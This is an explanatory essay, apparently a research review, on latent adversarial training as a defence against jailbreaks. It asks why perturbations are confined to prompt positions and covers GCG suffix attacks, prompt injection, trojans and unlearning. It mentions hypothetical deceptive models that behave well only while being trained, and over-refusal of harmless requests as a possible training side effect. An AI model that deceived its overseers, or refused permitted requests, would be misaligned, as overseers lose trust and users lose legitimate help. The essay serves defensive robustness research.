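# Perturbing the prompt but not the response in latent adversarial training

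## Prompts, responses and training against attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a neural network to behave well under attack. An optimiser searches for a small perturbation to the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that makes the network misbehave. A training step then changes the network's weights so that it behaves well despite the perturbation. For chat models, the misbehaviour is usually a harmful answer to a harmful request. Attackers obtain such answers with jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's training to refuse. In the best-known version of LAT for language models, the optimiser may perturb the prompt's activations but not the response's.

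*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates that version with the request "How can I make a bomb?" A model that withstands the attack begins its reply with "Sorry, I cannot", while one that does not begins with "Sure, here's how" and goes on to give instructions. Prompt positions are the places in the text occupied by the user's request, and response positions are those occupied by the model's reply, whether it refuses or complies.

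### How a chat model reads and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The bomb request is about seven tokens long, one for each word and one for the question mark.

The model never receives those seven tokens on their own. Software first wraps them in a chat template, a set of markers that show whose turn it is. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a library function that formats the separate messages into one string. In the example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a further marker can open the assistant's turn so that a response comes next. The model's reply extends the same string. The markers before the reply are part of the model's input, so they also sit at prompt positions, although the user typed none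 of them. Only these markers separate the prompt from the response, and the same weights process both.

The model then looks up each token in a table with one entry per vocabulary item to get its embedding, a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each position has its own vector, which starts as the embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. A perturbation that an optimiser adds at layer 4 likewise stays in the sum, where it is available to layer 5 and all the layers above it.

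Information moves between positions only through attention, the part of each layer that reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. In chat models attention is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "bomb" can include information from "make" but not from the question mark that comes later. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The first token of the reply, "Sorry" or "Sure", therefore comes from the vector at the last prompt position. The model adds the chosen token to the string and repeats the process to produce the next one.

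With causal attention, a token position can influence only itself and later positions. A change to the residual stream at "bomb" in the prompt, made at layer 4, can spread through later layers to every following position, including the whole response. A change at "Sure" in the response can affect the rest of the response but not the prompt.

### Training on a fixed response

When people use a chat model, it produces its response one token at a time, each depending on the tokens it has already chosen. Training usually works differently. The developers supply the whole response as fixed text, a practice known as teacher forcing, and the model only scores it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

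$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

One pass through the network computes every term of the sum, because causal attention stops each position from seeing the token it has to predict. The training loss is the negative of this score, so lowering the loss makes the supplied response more likely.

Developers can score any response in this way, including one that the model would almost never write. Given the bomb request and the text "Sure, here's how", the network assigns a probability to "here's" after "Sure", however improbable "Sure" was. Developers can therefore train on one prompt with two responses, a refusal to encourage and a harmful answer to discourage. During training, the network also computes activations for the prompt and the response together, so an optimiser could in principle perturb any of them.

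### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, where changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a network give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard statement of the problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

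Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The attacker can choose any perturbation $\delta$ in the set $S$. The maximisation inside the brackets is the inner loop, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The minimisation outside is the outer loop, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. Usually $S$ contains every perturbation up to some size $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget.

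The inner loop usually uses projected gradient descent. The algorithm finds the direction that would raise the loss fastest and moves the perturbation a small step that way. If the perturbation is now outside the budget, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this process, often about ten times. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) The outer loop then holds the perturbation fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed example.

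A search like this may miss the worst case, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and found that the peaks it reached were all about equally high. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits but only 46 per cent of small colour photographs.

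If the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed. An attack outside $S$ may still work as well as before, so the choice of $S$ determines which attacks the network is trained to resist.

### From tokens to continuous perturbations

Projected gradient descent needs an input that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. Tokens cannot change this way, so an attacker who works in text has to swap or add whole tokens.

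One common attack appends a suffix, often gibberish, to the request. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out that finding the best suffix is a combinatorial problem with exponentially many candidates. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known search method, uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, then runs the model on many of them to see which works. This is practical for one attack, but adversarial training needs new attacks throughout because the network keeps changing.

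R2D2, an earlier defence, trained on GCG suffixes and saved computation by updating each attack only every few steps. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one R2D2 attack still took 2,565 forward passes through the network and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients, while their own method needed 10 of each. One update of the weights took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their method, though R2D2 also used batches of 256 examples rather than 64, which may explain part of the gap.

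Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, is fast because it perturbs the prompt's embeddings instead of changing its tokens. It adds a separate small vector, within the budget $\epsilon$, to each token's embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so gradients can be used to optimize these perturbations directly. The perturbed vector for "bomb" will generally match no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type the resulting prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues still found that training against such prompts helped against most of the text attacks they tried.

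Continuous perturbations do not replace text attacks equally well in every setting. Chen and colleagues, who still describe adversarial training for language models as "extremely expensive", study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They tried a continuous inner loop that needed less computation and inserted ten trainable vectors into the hidden instructions. Across six configurations, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) was between 2.2 and 7.0 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent after plain training on fixed, written attacks. Some of the continuous runs also badly damaged the model's general abilities. In the worst, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell to 25.9 per cent, from 46.5 per cent before any training. Chen and colleagues went back to text attacks, with up to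 240 attempts per search. Their result is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because they studied a different threat and added new vectors, whereas CAT shifts the existing ones. It does show that the value of substituting continuous perturbations for text attacks has to be checked case by case.

### The origin of latent adversarial training

Embeddings are the first vectors a network computes, and the same optimiser can perturb deeper ones. Researchers in computer vision were doing this by 2018. Adam Jermyn proposed using it for AI safety in a forum post, *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022). He worried that a model might be deceptive, behaving well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, and badly once people start to rely on it.

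Jermyn imagined two systems, an "Agent" in training and a "Surgeon" that attacks it. After the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's internal activations that makes it do badly. The training step then updates the Agent to do well with the change in place. If an Agent misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem, a tester would have to solve the problem to expose the misbehavior through inputs. The Surgeon only has to find a change to the activations that has the same effect as the solution. Jermyn compared these changes to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent should learn not to act on.

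An unrestricted Surgeon always wins. If the Agent is being trained never to output the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer towards that word, and the Agent learns nothing useful from losing. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps a tenth of the activations in any layer, and capping the size of each edit. A commenter pointed out that a cap on each edit might prevent changes that need one large edit, and suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few big changes or many small ones. Later work has mostly done this by limiting the total length of the perturbation. Another commenter doubted that making the right internal edit was any easier than finding the right input. A third asked whether the training might simply teach the Agent to scramble its internals until the Surgeon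 could no longer find anything in them.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, put the idea to work on a chat model. They split the network in two, with $f$ for the layers below the attack and $g$ for the layers above it, and moved the perturbation from the input to the point between them:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

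The attack was untargeted, meaning it raised the loss on good behaviour without aiming at any particular bad behaviour. The researchers hoped that perturbing hidden layers, which represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, would expose failures that no one had thought to look for. In Llama-2-7b-chat, they perturbed the residual stream at layer 4 of 32.

The first results for text generation were mixed. LAT matched or beat embedding perturbations at making the model forget undesirable text. It was better at removing trojans (trigger words planted through the training data) on one dataset but worse on the other, and some settings entrenched the trojans further. Casper and colleagues found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, and they did not test jailbreaks.

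Their formula adds $\delta$ to $f(x)$ as though a hidden layer held a single object. In a chat model, the layer holds one vector for every position, and when the response is fixed text, the positions run from the first marker of the template to the last word of the answer. Jermyn restricted the layers, the number of edits and their size, but not the positions. Casper and colleagues named the layer they perturbed but not the positions. The choice of positions became pressing when Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attack a specific harmful answer to aim for, because the attack and the defence then used different responses to the same prompt. After "How can I make a bomb?", for example, the attack might use "Sure, here's how" and the defence "Sorry, I cannot", which raises the question of whether to perturb the positions of the prompt, the response or both.

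## How latent perturbations are confined to the prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt in their method, targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The method is called "targeted" because the attack aims at a chosen harmful response.

### The training data

Each training example is a triple: a harmful request $x$, a refusal $c$ and a harmful response $r$. To produce the requests, Sheshadri and colleagues showed Mistral-7B some examples from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and had it write similar ones. They kept requests of medium length, grouped similar ones and took one from each group. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B tuned to do what users ask, wrote the harmful responses. Llama2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals. The two responses to a request come from different models,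 so they may differ in length and wording.

### The inner loop

For each batch, projected gradient descent searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that lowers the attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x, \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x, \delta)\big).$$

Here $P(r \mid x, \delta)$ is the probability of the harmful response when $\delta$ is added to the prompt's activations. The first term falls as the harmful response becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. An untargeted attack would use only the second term.

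The second term matters most while the model still refuses. If the refusal has a probability of 0.99, the term is 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 0.01. Once the refusal is unlikely, $\delta$ is optimized almost entirely to make the harmful response more likely.

These probabilities have to be taken for each token separately. If a response has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about one in a million. The term $-\log(1-P)$ would then also be about one millionth and would give the optimiser almost no gradient. Applied to each token separately, the same term is 0.69 per token. Sheshadri and colleagues write $P$ for the whole response in their jailbreak formulas, but they write out the sum over tokens in their unlearning formulas.

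### The outer loop

The outer loop then lowers the same expression with the two responses exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = \underbrace{-\log P(c \mid x, \delta)}_{\text{toward loss}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log\big(1 - P(r \mid x, \delta)\big)}_{\text{away loss}}.$$

With the perturbation still in place, the toward loss makes "Sorry, I cannot" more likely and the away loss makes "Sure, here's how" less likely.

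The away loss, $-\log(1-P)$, has already fallen to 0.01 when a harmful token's probability is 0.01, so making the token even less likely barely reduces the loss. The simpler $\log P$ also falls as the harmful response becomes less likely, but it has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers it by 4.6, and another cut by the same factor lowers it by 4.6 again, so training could keep reducing the loss long after the probability of the harmful text had become negligible. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), which uses LAT as a baseline for its own defence, writes the objective as a plain difference between the loss on the refusal and the loss on the harmful response, and this version also has no lower bound.

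A model could satisfy both terms by refusing every request, harmful or not. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a third loss, on ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, with no perturbation present. They used two versions of it. In the Llama 2 runs, the model trains on the dataset's own answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x).$$

In the Llama 3 runs, the third loss is a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original. This penalty only keeps the model close to its original behavior, whereas the other version of the loss trains it to imitate the dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL penalty generally worked better, and they suspect that it helps most when the model's own answers are already better than those in the dataset.

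Later work has combined these parts differently. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies LAT to stop models from leaking information and uses both benign losses, with the KL penalty at half weight. It describes its loss on safe answers as "clean" and mentions the perturbation only in the away term. A model trained this way learns not to leak under attack, but it is trained to give the safe answer only without the perturbation. In the original method, the model is trained to produce the refusal under attack.

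### Layers, budget and steps

Casper and colleagues had perturbed one layer, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several usually worked better. They settled on four, spread roughly evenly through the network. In the jailbreak runs these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama2-7B-chat. The inner loop optimises all four perturbations together, because a change at layer 8 alters the activations that the layer-16 perturbation is added to. Each layer has its own limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's $L_2$ norm. The jailbreak runs also perturbed the token embeddings, as in CAT. They needed nine times as many passes through the network as the same refusal training without attacks, and each run took less than 12 hours on a single GPU.

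The same method works with other losses. To remove backdoors (here, trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests), Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another relative to a frozen copy. The inner loop finds perturbations that make the model prefer the wrong response, and the outer loop trains the model to prefer the right one despite them. They perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and trained for 1,024 steps with a batch size of 16.

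Sheshadri and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ by trying a range of values. Two reimplementations from 2026 illustrate typical settings. Assogba and colleagues used a budget of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each iteration had 16 inner steps followed by 4 weight updates, and training lasted 500 steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* used a budget of 2.0, with 8 inner steps and 2 weight updates in each of 60 outer steps. Both reimplementations used each attack for several weight updates, which saves computation, but the later updates rely on an attack computed for earlier weights.

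It is hard to say whether 6.0 is large. Casper and colleagues wrote that the size of a latent perturbation has no clear meaning and that they knew no principled way to choose it. One difficulty is that the constraint $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$ may apply to all the prompt's vectors at a layer taken together, or to each position's vector separately. With a 12-token prompt and an $\epsilon$ of 6.0, a perturbation spread evenly under a joint cap has a length of at most $6/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.7$ at each position. Under separate caps, it can have a length of 6 at every position, or 20.8 in total. The gap grows with prompt length, reaching a factor of ten at 100 tokens, so two laboratories could report the same $\epsilon$ and run attacks of very different strength.

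Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step of length 1 may be trivial in one direction and far outside the normal range in another. Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch. They also tried rescaling the distance to account for this variation, but the rescaling didn't clearly change their results. Sheshadri and colleagues combined a similar rescaling with a smaller set of trainable weights when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

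### The position mask

Write $h_t$ for the residual-stream vector at position $t$ in one of the attacked layers. The position mask $m_t$ is 1 at prompt positions and 0 at response positions, and the attacked network continues with

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + m_t\,\delta_t.$$

Sheshadri and colleagues leave the mask implicit in their formulas. They add $\delta$ to $f(x)$, the activations of the prompt, so $\delta$ has one vector for each prompt token and none for the response.

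They justify the restriction in half a sentence: "the model and attacker are optimized using different completions to prompts". The bomb request shows what they mean. It has seven tokens, and if the chat template adds five markers, the prompt has 12. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, a perturbation of four layers has

$$12 \times 4{,}096 \times 4 = 196{,}608$$

entries. All of them apply equally well whether the text that follows is the refusal or the harmful response, because the first 12 positions are the same in both cases.

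If the harmful response has 20 tokens and the refusal has 7, perturbing the harmful response as well would add $20 \times 4{,}096 \times 4 = 327{,}680$ entries. When the outer loop processes the refusal, 212,992 of these entries would have no corresponding position. The rest would be applied to different tokens from those they were fitted to, for example to "Sorry" instead of "Sure", so the perturbation would no longer be the attack that the inner loop had found.

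This is a good reason not to reuse a response-side perturbation from one response on the other. It does not rule out response-side perturbations, since there are at least two ways around the mismatch.

The first is to give each response its own perturbation. Both loops score both responses, with opposite objectives, so the inner loop could fit one set of vectors to the harmful response and another to the refusal, and the outer loop could reuse each set with its response. But the two responses would then no longer start from the same perturbed state. When only the prompt is perturbed, both responses follow the same perturbed prompt, and training changes which one is likely. This matches the situation in deployment after a model has processed a jailbreak but before it has generated any of its response.

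The second is to add the same vector at every token position, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do at layer 10 in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. Such a perturbation has only as many entries as the layer is wide, and it fits a text of any length, but it cannot treat "bomb" differently from "make". Chen, Wang and colleagues compensate by training 64 vectors at a time, with a reward for pushing the model in different directions.

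Another common argument for the mask is that someone attacking a model through a chat window can change only the prompt, but Sheshadri and colleagues do not rely on it when they introduce the restriction. They report trying different layers and budgets, but they report no run without the mask.

Their unlearning runs show what happens when a text has no prompt. Here the aim is to make a model forget a body of text, such as the Harry Potter books or documents about biology and hacking that could help someone do harm. A page of a novel does not divide into a request and a reply. The attack loss for a passage with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$ is

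$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid f(t_{<j}) + \delta\big),$$

where $t_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before $t_j$. The perturbation is added to the activations of the passage itself, and so to the very positions from which the network predicts the next words. The attack tries to bring the passage back, and the away loss then makes the same passage less likely with the perturbation still present. Since both are scored on one text, there is no second response for the perturbation to fail to fit, and the stated reason for a mask does not arise.

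### From the prompt to the response

A perturbation confined to the prompt can affect the response only through attention. If the attack perturbs "bomb" in the prompt at layer 16, the vector at "Sure" in the response is unchanged up to that layer and begins to differ only in later layers.

The layer at which a perturbation is applied determines how many later layers can carry its effect from the prompt to the response. A perturbation at layer 8 has 24 layers in which to spread, while one at layer 30 has only the top one or two, depending on how one counts. A perturbation at the prompt token "bomb" after the last attention step could not affect the response.

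The last prompt position, usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn, is an exception. The model predicts the first word of the response from the vector at that position, so a perturbation there can favour "Sure" over "Sorry" without passing through attention, even when it is applied at layer 30.

For a harmful response of 20 tokens, the last prompt position predicts the first token, and the first 19 response positions predict the other 19. The final response position predicts whatever comes next, which the loss may not include. A prompt-side attack directly affects only the first of those 20 predictions and affects the rest through attention. During training, the gradient flows from the loss on the response tokens back through the attention layers to the prompt.

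### Why perturbing the response is easier

The mask has a further effect, which follows from how a language model computes token probabilities. After the last layer, the model gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $u_v \cdot h_t$, where $u_v$ is a fixed vector for that token and $h_t$ is the final vector at the current position. If one token's score is $g$ higher than another's, that token is $e^g$ times as likely.

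Suppose that the model prefers token $a$, while the attack wants token $b$. The gap between them is

$$g = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h_t.$$

An attacker who can add $\delta_t$ to the vector at this position changes the gap by $(u_a-u_b)\cdot\delta_t$. For a perturbation of a given length, the largest reduction comes from pointing it directly away from $u_a - u_b$, so the shortest perturbation that closes the gap has length

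$$\|\delta_t\|_2 = \frac{g}{\|u_a - u_b\|_2}.$$

Suppose the attacker wants "here's" after "Sure", but the model's logit for "but" is higher by 8, which makes "but" about 3,000 times as likely. If $u_a-u_b$ has length 2, a perturbation of length 4 in the best direction makes the two words equally likely, and one of length 5 makes "here's" about seven times as likely as "but". The attacker can calculate this direction from the model's output weights without a search.

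This leaves out the other words in the vocabulary and the normalisation step that rescales the vector before scoring. It also assumes that no layers remain above the perturbation. That is nearly true at layer 30, but a response-side perturbation at layer 8 still has to pass through most of the network, so its advantage should be smaller there.

An attacker with access to the whole response can do the same at each of the 19 response positions, using a different vector each time. If each position has its own budget of 6.0, the attacker can use a push of length 5 at all of them. If the positions share that budget, it can't, because the pushes would have a combined length of about 21.8. It would then have to concentrate its pushes on the words that are hardest to make the model produce.

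A prompt-side attacker has no such freedom. For small perturbations, the change in the gap at response position $t$ is approximately

$$\Delta g_t \approx \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{prompt}} \nabla_{h_p} g_t \cdot \delta_p.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_p} g_t$ measures how strongly position $p$ of the prompt can influence the prediction at $t$ through attention. The same vectors $\delta_p$ appear in the sum for every $t$, so one set of changes to the prompt has to make all 20 tokens of the harmful response more likely and, through the second term of the attack loss, make the refusal unlikely. The most obvious way to do both is to change how the network represents the request, for instance whether it represents the request as harmful, much as a successful jailbreak does.

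The position mask provides much of the protection that Jermyn sought from keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers. The attack can work as high as layer 30, but it can directly affect only the first word of the response. At layer 30, the model defends that word mainly by widening the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" until the attack's budget is too small to close it. This probably concentrates some of the training on how a response begins. These effects are predictions from the structure of the network, since no published comparison with an unmasked version of targeted LAT isolates them.

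### Perturbation, loss and response prefixes

Latent adversarial training involves three independent choices: where to add the perturbation, where to compute the loss, and which response prefixes (the opening words already in place when the model predicts the next one) to give the model. Prompt-only perturbation restricts only the first choice, so the model can still be trained on the response.

| Method | Where the perturbation is added | Where the loss is computed | Response prefixes in training |
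|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT against jailbreaks | Prompt positions at four layers | Tokens of the refusal and of the harmful response | Beginnings of refusals and of harmful responses |
| Targeted LAT for unlearning, by the away loss | The passage to be forgotten | Tokens of the same passage | None, because the text has no response |
| Target-free LAT | Every token position at layer 10 | Activations at layer 20 in the inner loop, tokens of the refusal in the outer loop | Beginnings of refusals |

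The table leaves out the losses on harmless text. The last row shows how much the three can differ. In the method of Chen, Wang and colleagues, the inner loop searches for vectors that cause large and varied changes at layer 20, without using a harmful response. Only the outer loop compares the model's output with a text, which is always a refusal. Their perturbation covers more positions than that of Sheshadri and colleagues, but their model is trained on fewer kinds of response.

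In targeted LAT against jailbreaks, both loops use the harmful response as fixed text and do not perturb it directly. In the outer loop, the away loss makes "how" less likely after the model has read "Sure, here's", but does not specify what should replace it. The toward loss trains the model to refuse only at the start of a response and after the opening words of a refusal, so "Sorry" is never a target after "Sure, here's how".

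## The argument from what an attacker can change

Someone who attacks a model through a chat window can type the prompt but not the model's reply. This suggests another reason to perturb only the prompt:

1. The attacker chooses the prompt and nothing else.
2. The model writes the response, one token at a time.
3. The attacker can therefore affect the activations at response positions in only two ways: through the activations at prompt positions, and through the tokens that the model then samples.
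4. Training should give the simulated attacker the same access as the real one.
5. Training should therefore perturb the prompt's activations and leave the response's alone.

No paper on latent adversarial training appears to make this argument, so it is a reconstruction. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a different reason, that the attack and the defence use different responses. Xhonneux and colleagues come closer, because they define adversarial training over the perturbations "allowed by the threat model" (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) and perturb only the prompt's embeddings. But they chose these perturbations to save computation, not because an attacker could make them. They start from an attacker who adds a suffix to the request, whereas their perturbations add no tokens.

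Step 3 holds for any model with causal attention. With the weights and the response text fixed, only the prompt can change the response's activations. The step from there to the conclusion is weaker because the conclusion covers only one of the two routes. Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to sample "Sure". Every later position can then attend to that word. A prompt-side perturbation imitates what the jailbreak did to the prompt, but only the choice of training text can put "Sure" into the response. The argument therefore concerns where to perturb, not which response prefixes or losses to use in training.

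### Whether response-side perturbations waste training

A claim about efficiency would strengthen the argument. An optimiser that can add any vector at 20 response positions and four layers can produce activations that no prompt would cause. Training the model to withstand them would waste computation on situations that never arise, and might make the model less useful.

Nobody appears to have measured this. One could test it directly by training two models, one with the position mask and one without, on the same data and with the same amount of computation, then comparing how well they resist text attacks and answer harmless requests. A test that needs less computation would be to record how real jailbreaks shift the response's activations and check how closely each kind of perturbation reproduces that shift.

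The result is hard to predict because whether an attacker can produce a given activation does not depend only on whether it is in the prompt or the response. A real jailbreak changes activations in both. By layer 16, for example, the vector at "Sure" already differs from what it would have been after the plain request. A response-side perturbation at layer 16 could produce that same vector directly, so some response-side perturbations match real attacks.

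Prompt-side perturbations also miss some states that real prompts cause. A perturbation at layer 8 leaves the response's activations below that layer unchanged, whereas rewording the prompt affects them from the first attention layer onward. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced this gap in their jailbreak runs by also perturbing the embeddings. A real attacker can also make the prompt longer, which gives the response more positions to attend to, but a perturbation only changes the vectors at existing positions.

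### Perturbed prompts that nobody could type

Prompt-side perturbations have much the same problem as response-side ones, since most of them match no real prompt either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{54}$ prompts of 12 tokens, and each produces a single set of activations. These sets are isolated points in the continuous, 196,608-dimensional space that the optimiser searches, so it would land exactly on one only by coincidence. It might land near one, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

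The perturbation budget can exclude every real prompt except the original. Xhonneux and colleagues set theirs at 0.05 times the average length of a token embedding for Llama 2 and Mistral, 0.075 times for Zephyr, and 0.1 times for Gemma and Phi-3. Replacing one word with another is a much larger change. If two embeddings have the average length and point in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the budget. The original prompt is then probably the only real one within reach. The simulated attacker cannot replace even one word, which is what real attackers do, although it can make changes that they cannot. This training therefore does not give the simulated attacker the access that step 4 requires, although it did help against most of the text attacks that Xhonneux and colleagues tried.

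Casper and colleagues used unreachable states on purpose. They want models to cope with unforeseen differences between development and deployment, including trojans, jailbreaks, new kinds of attack and rare events. They state that they are not considering an attacker with access to the model's activations. Real inputs usually cannot produce every possible set of activations in a network's layers, and they argue that the method is promising for this reason. A developer who trains only on inputs known to cause failures is limited to failures that someone has already found. An optimiser that is not restricted to activations that real inputs can produce may be able to trigger failures that nobody has found.

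Casper and colleagues' experiments on images give this idea some support. Changing a photograph's pixels produces another possible photograph, but perturbed activations may not match any photograph, so images allow a comparison between realistic and unrealistic perturbations. The researchers planted eight trojans in an image classifier, then trained it further with either pixel or latent perturbations. They tested the results on 18 kinds of attack that neither version had trained on, and summarised each method's trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness as the area under a curve. Latent perturbations improved this area by 68 per cent more than pixel perturbations did, both for the new attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch in the image. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5 per cent. Most of the models trained on pixel perturbations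 resisted the new attacks less well than before that training.

Realistic perturbations are therefore not always better. The experiment doesn't show which positions to perturb in a chat model, since an image classifier doesn't generate a response. The advantage was also much smaller for a text classifier, at about 1 per cent. That test compared hidden-layer perturbations with embedding perturbations, and neither kind corresponds to real text.

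A defender of the mask can stop claiming that it makes perturbations realistic and argue only that it makes them act through the prompt, as an attacker must. A jailbreak and a prompt-side perturbation both succeed only if the layers that carry information from the request to the reply fail to produce a refusal, and training can then strengthen those layers. A response-side perturbation can bypass them, so a model that learns to resist it may learn little that helps against a jailbreak.

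This reply is plausible, but it turns a point of principle into a prediction. Step 4 now requires the simulated attacker to have the same entry point as the real one, though not the same powers. It is an empirical question whether the entry point matters when the perturbations are unrealistic anyway. The reasoning of Casper and colleagues applies equally to the response, where an impossible state might also expose an otherwise hidden failure. Some researchers who want to stop jailbreaks perturb positions beyond the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues add the same vector at every position, and Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, remove components linked to refusal at every layer and position during training.

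### Perturbations that stand for rewordings

The case for perturbing only the prompt is clearest when the perturbation represents a change that could happen only to the prompt. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) developed Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing to help models answer a question equally well however the user words it. There is no attacker in this setting, and the perturbation represents a wording that the model happens to handle poorly.

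Fu and Barez first measured how real rewordings affect a model. They used RobustAlpaca, a benchmark of 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. For some questions, Llama-2-13b-chat's best answer across the wordings scored twice as high as its worst. They then compared the activations at the last token of each wording, halfway through the network. The activations for the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be unusually far from those for the original question, and this distance was moderately correlated with the loss of quality (rank correlation 0.36).

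The inner loop therefore looks for the largest perturbation of the question that leaves its meaning intact. As a stand-in for meaning, Fu and Barez use the loss on a good answer. If $J_0$ is that loss for the original question and $J_\delta$ the loss for the perturbed one, the inner loop solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change in the loss instead of the size of the perturbation, which is made as large as possible within that limit. Projected gradient descent cannot enforce this limit, so Fu and Barez add to the objective a penalty that increases for as long as the perturbation breaks the limit. The outer loop is the same as in ordinary LAT.

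To evaluate the method, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with answers from GPT-4. For each question, the worst win rate counts only the wording on which the model did worst, and the average win rate counts all the paraphrases.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B, worst | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, worst | Mistral 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
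| Fine-tuning with written paraphrases added | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Training for the same answer to each paraphrase | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

On the worst wordings, the method did better than ordinary fine-tuning and about as well as adding written paraphrases. It had the best average for both models, though its lead on Llama 3 was tiny. This is modest evidence that perturbations matching no real sentence can substitute for real rewordings. The differences are small for a test of 100 questions, and the scores do not seem stable. On Llama 3, the full method's worst win rate was 1.99 in the main comparison but 4.98 in a separate experiment, where removing the limit on the loss cut it to 1.56.

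Targeted LAT has no check on meaning, and it could not use this one, because an attack on a refusal has to raise the loss on the good answer. Without a check, a perturbation might make the network treat the bomb request as a question about bath bombs. The explosives instructions in the harmful response make such a perturbation less likely, since they are an unlikely answer to that question, but the opening "Sure, here's how" suits both questions. If the attack did find such a perturbation, the outer loop would train the model to refuse in a state close to the one a harmless question produces. This may be one cause of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), though nobody appears to have tested it.

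### Who writes each token

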